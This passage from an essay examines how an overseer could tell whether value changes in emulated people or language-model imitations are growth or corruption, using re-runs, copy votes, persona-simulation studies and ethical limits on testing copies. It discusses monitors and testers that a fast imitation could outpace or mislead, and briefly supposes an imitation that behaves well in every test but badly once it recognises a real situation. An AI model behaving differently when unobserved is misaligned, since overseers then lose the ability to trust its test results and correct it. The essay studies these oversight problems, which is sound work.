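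The copies of the saved state help separate two parts of the change. Suppose that, after hearing both summaries, 64 copies admit that "once I've saved a bit more" was always an excuse, but only 15 accept giving nearly everything away. Giving up the stinginess then looks like growth by the clerk's own standards, while the scale of the giving remains in doubt. The overseer could let the imitation give away its own money without putting it in charge of a charity's reserves. None of these results makes the thirty years acceptable, and the overseer should change how it treats its clerks whatever it decides about this one.

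*Case 3, the engineer.* When the overseer repeats the hour with small changes, such as a different time of day, 97 copies come out revering all living things and indifferent to their families. This result alone could mean that the experience reveals something nearly anyone like her would see. To test that, the overseer keeps the music, the lights and the pacing, but replaces the living things with a flag. If 88 copies then come out revering the flag, the environment evidently produces reverence for whatever is in it.

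The overseer then shows copies the same living things for an hour without the music and lights. Suppose only 2 of them lose interest in their families, but 35 care noticeably more about other species. Some of the engineer's new concern may therefore be a response to something real, whereas her indifference to her family seems to come from the staging. The sensible decision is to go back to the saved state, tell it what happened, and offer it the hour without the music and lights. It might then gain whatever insight there was without losing interest in the family. This would be impossible for a human convert, because nobody can return her to her state before the conversion.

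### What agreement between copies can't show

Agreement among copies, as with the engineer's 97, shows that a result is repeatable. It doesn't show that the change was good, because a bad influence can be as repeatable as a good argument. If 96 of the judge's 100 copies had stopped caring about strangers, the order of the books would no longer explain the change, but the judge might have a weakness for a certain kind of bad argument, which every copy would share.

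Finnveden and colleagues recommend majority votes among copies for drift that is effectively random, and say that redundancy easily removes uncorrelated errors. Voting can't remove an error that all the copies share. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the judge has a blind spot that makes every copy get the question wrong, and that otherwise each copy is independently right 90% of the time. A single copy is then right 63% of the time (0.7 × 0.9). A majority of 100 copies is right about 70% of the time, and adding more copies can't raise that above 70%.

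Research on language models shows that more consistent answers aren't necessarily better. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model trained on rewards for its own moral arguments. Reversing the order of two options changed its verdict in 14.3% of pairs of difficult cases before the training and 6.6% afterwards. But the model became slightly more likely to accept the user's framing of a problem (7.5% of the time, up from 5.2%). When it heard the same conflict from each side, it sided with whoever was telling the story about as often as before. An imitation could likewise reach the same conclusions regardless of the order in which it reads its material, and still believe whatever the person it is talking to wants it to believe.

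The same problem affects the testers if they are copies too. A copy of the judge that questions the changed imitation for a month may be convinced by the same argument. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that if even a few testers suspect this has happened, they should raise the alarm and have everyone involved reset to an earlier state. This fails if the argument persuades every copy of the judge, because then none of them will raise the alarm.

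The overseer could give the same twenty years of reading to imitations of other people, such as a nurse, a farmer and a priest. If they still care about strangers afterwards, the overseer has reason to suspect that something peculiar to the judge caused the change. If they all stop caring, the books can persuade many kinds of people, but someone still has to work out whether the books' arguments are any good.

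## Where those tests could fail

Re-running the judge's twenty years is informative only if a copy of the judge changes as the judge would have. If 22 copies stop caring about strangers because the imitation is slightly inaccurate, the overseer learns nothing about the judge. Nobody can emulate a human brain yet, so the evidence on accuracy comes from language models that imitate particular people.

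### How closely models imitate particular people

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, used a language model to imitate 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer first talked with each person for about two hours about their life and opinions. The model (Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, in the current version of the study) then predicted their answers to the General Social Survey, a standard survey of American attitudes. The table shows how often various methods picked the exact answer the person had given.

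| Basis for the prediction | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Age, race, politics and similar facts | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the person's other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, using a different model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

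People change some of their answers after two weeks, so 79.5% is a sensible benchmark. Given the interview and the other survey answers, Claude closed about two-thirds of the gap between guessing the most common answer and that benchmark. That is impressive, but the extra information didn't help predict how much people would share with others or trust them in games played for real money. An overseer deciding what to do about the clerk's imitation would care more about its choices with money than about its survey answers.

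Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built "digital twins" from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then gave the people and their twins 19 new studies on topics such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the twins averaged 0.748, models given only 14 basic facts about each person averaged 0.746, and random answers averaged 0.629. The average correlation between people's answers and their twins' was about 0.20, so the twins poorly predicted how one person would differ from another.

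*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) did much better with 500 members of a German household survey, reaching a correlation of 0.59, but its test questions came from the same survey as the background information. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and populations. Still, it makes sense that someone's answers to hundreds of questions about work and family would help predict their next answer on those subjects, but a change of values often raises questions the person has never been asked.

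Sounding like someone is a different skill from predicting what they would do. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes an imitation of one of its authors, built from ten years of messages. Friends and colleagues chatted with the author and the imitation about problems such as getting a baby elephant off a skyscraper. They identified the real author in 13 of 20 rounds, which is compatible with guessing given so few rounds. A family might therefore immediately recognise the person's voice in an imitation that was wrong about what the person would do.

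### Whether imitations change as people do

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, asked 391 people in Britain for their views on three topics, including a universal basic income. They then read three online comments on each topic and gave their views again. Six models predicted each participant's new view from the starting view, some personal details and the same comments.

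Five of the six models showed no overall bias in one direction. But the models changed position more often than people did, and by less each time. Their rankings of which comments were most convincing had almost no relation to the participants' rankings. When the models also had to predict the starting views, all six failed. Pohl and colleagues warn that errors could build up over many rounds of discussion, though they tested only one.

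*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) also reports that models give way to other people's opinions more easily than humans do. If the model imitating the judge yields a little to every argument it reads, its views could drift far over twenty years, even though the judge might have dismissed most of those arguments.

Imitations can also appear to change when nothing has happened to them. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) compares real people, who answered the same questions ten days apart, with simulated people, who answered them twice independently. The real people switched sides 8.1% of the time. On one model, people simulated with established methods switched 14.9% to 18.1% of the time. On another, most methods produced less switching than in real people, with one producing a rate of only 0.4%. An overseer who took 8%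 as normal would raise false alarms about the first model and could overlook real changes in the second.

Models can also drift out of an assigned character during long runs. In *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025), seven models played fictional characters through conversations of more than a hundred rounds. The models stayed in character less well as the conversations went on, especially when users gave them ordinary tasks, and their personality scores moved towards those they had with no character to play.

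The clerk's imitation spent thirty years on ordinary tasks and became generous. Perhaps the drudgery changed it as it would have changed the clerk. But if the imitation runs on a language model, the model may have gradually stopped imitating the clerk and gone back to being a helpful assistant. More re-runs wouldn't settle this, because every copy could do the same. The overseer could ask the underlying model the same questions without having it imitate anyone, and see whether the imitation's values had moved towards the model's answers. Even that wouldn't be conclusive, since the real clerk might have become kinder too.

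Long philosophical discussion differs from the judge's imitation and may have its own effects. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes models that kept their usual assistant character while coding but drifted from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. These conversations lasted at most 15 turns, and the models weren't imitating anyone in particular.

Better construction can reduce drift. *Point of Order* (2025) reports that, in long simulations of civic meetings, models trained on the speakers' words drifted less than models only instructed to imitate them. *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories* (2026) reports that a memory of life events helped models match how people's answers change between life stages. But it adds that these simulated people "are not digital replicas" and that nobody should use them for consequential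 decisions about individuals, which are the decisions an overseer would want them for.

Inaccuracy in the saved state most damages tests of process legitimacy. A saved state may answer familiar questions fairly well, and the overseer can sometimes check its answers with the living original. But a re-run shows what changes the imitation, which may not be what changes the person. So far, the arguments that sway models seem to differ from the ones that sway people.

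### What a faithful copy might still become

Cohen and Hutter argue that imitation is safe because a system that wiped out humanity would be very unlike any human. They also answer six arguments that an advanced imitator would be dangerous. One is that part of the system might develop its own aims and hide them by imitating well during training. They reply that such a part could only be useful in training by approving the human-like output, which is trivial, so further training should turn it into something more useful. They admit that this reply isn't conclusive, because it depends on how the system is built.

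Even if they are right and the imitation does just what the person would do, it could still become callous, because people sometimes do. Comparing an imitation with humans is reassuring because we know roughly how humans behave over ordinary lives, with sleep, families and other people who think at the same speed. But nobody has lived through 38 years in a fortnight, so there is no record of such a life for an imitation to learn from or for an overseer to check it against.

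The 2025 proposal to build AI out of emulated people describes part of this difficulty. The imitation has to copy someone who is also learning, and after a single upload it would tend to drift from the original unless it kept studying them. Constant study might keep the two close, but it would also hold the copy back if the copy was the one improving.

### Judging someone who thinks a thousand times faster

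When an overseer takes an hour for lunch, an imitation running at a thousand times normal speed goes unsupervised for nearly six weeks of its own time. If the judge's imitation writes 2,000 words a day for its twenty years, which take about a week of ordinary time, it produces 14.6 million words. Someone reading 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, would need four months to read them, during which the imitation could live another three centuries.

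The overseer therefore has to rely on summaries, or on copies of the saved state that run as fast as the imitation but know less. Those copies may reject a sound discovery, as the medieval doctor might reject a two-page case against bleeding his patients. They may also accept a mistake. Suppose the imitation of a hospital manager comes back with a polished argument that the poor are happier without medical help, and the mistake is in a statistical appendix that would take a month to understand. With only an afternoon to review it, the saved state could miss the mistake and accept the argument.

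Current models would make this worse, since they give in too easily and are convinced by different arguments than the people they imitate. The less-informed supervisors that Finnveden and colleagues propose could still block an obviously disastrous action, such as emptying the hospital's account, but blocking it wouldn't settle whether a change of values was growth.

Finnveden and colleagues also suggest monitoring parts of a system's internal activity, so that a supervisor could notice a large change of goals without hearing the argument that caused it. The supervisor would then know that the imitation had changed, but not whether it had improved. Testers may also be unable to stage some situations, such as ones that take many years to unfold. An imitation that recognised such a situation as real could behave badly in it, even after behaving well in every test.

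The continuity test is most affected by this gap in understanding because it depends on the opinion of an earlier self who doesn't know what the later self knows. An outside panel may know as little as the earlier self, but it can wait to see what happens to the patients.

### Ideas that are dangerous to consider

One response is to keep imitations away from ideas that might corrupt them. The difficulty is that some of those ideas may be improvements.

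Some people who think about humanity's long-term future call a value system a *trap* if it is both viral and bad. It is viral for someone if just considering it gives them more than a 50% chance of adopting it permanently. It is bad if it is at most 1% as good as the values they would reach through perfect reflection. A simple example is a creed that forbids its followers to consider any other creed. Human followers rarely obey such a rule completely, but an imitation that could edit its own mind might.

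People have to refuse to consider some ideas to avoid being corrupted by them, but they also have to consider strange ideas if they want to find better values. Like corrupting ideas, the best ideas probably spread easily, because true claims are generally easier to defend than false ones. Someone therefore has to separate the good ideas that spread easily from the bad ones without considering any of them closely enough to adopt it.

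Exposing 100 isolated copies to an idea would show whether most of them adopt it, but not whether it is a trap. After reading a former slave's memoir, 95 of 100 copies of a slave trader might become abolitionists, and that change would be moral growth.

There are several ideas for telling traps from discoveries:

- *Check whether converts can change back.* This would catch many cults. But someone who has really understood that slaves suffer is also hard to argue out of it.
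- *Listen only to value systems that allow further listening.* This is a cheap rule that excludes the crudest traps. A subtler one could permit its followers to read anything and make them find all of it boring.
- *Look inside the mind.* The overseer could check whether an argument persuaded a copy through reasoning it would accept or by exploiting a quirk of its brain. This requires a list of acceptable ways to change one's mind, and one critic doubts that anyone could write it in advance.

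None of these is good enough to use alone, but an overseer can at least keep the exposed copies away from real decisions while it investigates.

An overseer too wary of traps could also block reflection that people want, as tools against drift can. Finnveden and colleagues describe how an institution could build simple AI systems to recognise troublesome arguments and keep everyone else from ever encountering them. Even an incoherent set of values could then last indefinitely. For an imitation, this would be reward lock-in under the saved state's values.

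Finnveden and colleagues think it could plausibly be good for an institution to resist changes to its values except from a few sources it endorses, such as voting or moral reflection. But building such an institution might require some of the same tools as freezing its values entirely, so a great deal depends on who chooses the exceptions.

This mainly weakens reflective endorsement as a test. An imitation's approval of its values is little evidence of moral growth if the overseer has withheld the best objections to them, and an imitation trapped in corrupted values will approve of them especially firmly.

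### Wei Dai's doubts about relying on copied people

Even if the overseer accepts these risks and lets imitations of thoughtful people reflect for as long as they like, the imitations may not work out what to value. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, raised this doubt in the 2025 discussion of emulated people.

According to Dai, there may be facts about how a person should turn a muddle of feelings and moral intuitions into definite preferences, or there may be no such facts, and all anyone can do is think until they make up their mind. Relying on emulated people makes most sense if there are no such facts. If there are, an emulated person might lack the ability to find them, or any interest in looking. Since philosophers disagree so widely about this, Dai questioned whether anyone should rest a safety plan on one answer.

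The proposal's author thought the second view was basically right but denied that the plan depended on it, because if there were facts to find, some emulated people might find them or build a system that could. They would have plenty of time to do so once the immediate danger from AI had passed. The author also conceded that even one person's values may not settle on a single answer, and that the result probably depends on the person's environment. This concession matters a lot for reflective endorsement, because an overseer controls an imitation's environment.

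Dai also feared what badly mistaken people might do with the resources of whole stars or galaxies. The author proposed laws for emulated people and careful selection of the first few groups for philosophical ability. Dai answered that many people would oppose this selection because the groups would contain far more atheists than the general population. Dai also asked why the first group would upload everyone else once it had power, and the author couldn't guarantee that it would.

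Dai preferred to pause AI development for decades, work out how philosophy makes progress, and then build an AI adviser that is extremely good at philosophy. The author would welcome a pause but doubted it could last very long, and didn't know how to build such an adviser safely.

Dai seems right that a faithful copy inherits its original's limits as a thinker, and extra time won't remove all of them. The author's reply is stronger as a comparison of plans, because nobody has shown how to build Dai's adviser either. When an overseer is judging a single changed imitation of a poor reasoner, Dai's point is a reason to give the imitation's approval of the change less weight, however many years it has spent thinking.

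### What the tests might do to the copies

Peng and colleagues say one attraction of language models is that they can simulate harmful situations "without ethical risk". This is reasonable if the model has no interests that the situation could harm. But Finnveden and colleagues think that frequent resets and some kinds of testing would raise "severe ethical problems" if used on human minds, and that AI systems might have morally important interests too.

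They add that engineers may be able to design AI minds that such treatment doesn't harm. This helps much less with human imitations. Most people would mind losing a year of their life to a reset, so an imitation that didn't mind would be a poor copy of them.

Making an imitation more like the person therefore makes its re-runs more informative but harder to justify ethically, because there is more reason to think that it can suffer. Accurate behaviour doesn't prove that an imitation has experiences. A novelist can write a widow's letters without grieving, and a language model might predict her survey answers without feeling anything. This is a fair reason to doubt that today's models can suffer, but it is less convincing for a detailed emulation of the widow's brain, which would also be the most informative imitation to test.

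Running 100 copies of the judge through twenty years of reading adds up to 2,000 subjective years. The copies have rest and good company, so those years might be pleasant, and the main question is what happens to the copies afterwards. Storing them is better than deleting them, since the overseer could restart them if it later decided it owed them something. To show how much testers could learn about someone's goals, Finnveden and colleagues imagine much harsher tests of a copied human, including stressful conversations, drugs, direct changes to brain chemistry and years in artificial surroundings.

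Using fewer copies would reduce the harm. If 22% of the judge's copies become indifferent to strangers, there is about an 8% chance that none of ten copies would (0.78¹⁰). Ten copies are therefore enough for a first look, though they would give only a rough estimate of how common the change is.

The overseer could also ask the saved state for consent. But a copy that agreed at the start may beg to stop in its third year, and, as with Parfit's nobleman, it is unclear whether the earlier self can bind the later one. Copies should therefore be free to leave. This would make the results harder to interpret, because the copies that leave might be the ones that were about to change.

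Secrecy makes abuse more likely. One participant in the 2025 discussion feared that people would fill private servers with emulations and do whatever they liked to them without anyone being able to detect it. The author expected people to put an enormous amount of work into a plan before uploading became practical. Any such plan would also have to restrain overseers who test copies in private. The outside panel should be able to inspect the tests as well as their results.

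These ethical limits weaken the process legitimacy test most, because the direct way to check whether something caused a change is to repeat it. To confirm that thirty years alone made the clerk's imitation generous, the overseer would have to put more copies through thirty years alone. The gentler re-run, with company and rest, removes both the loneliness and the exhaustion, so it can't show which was responsible.
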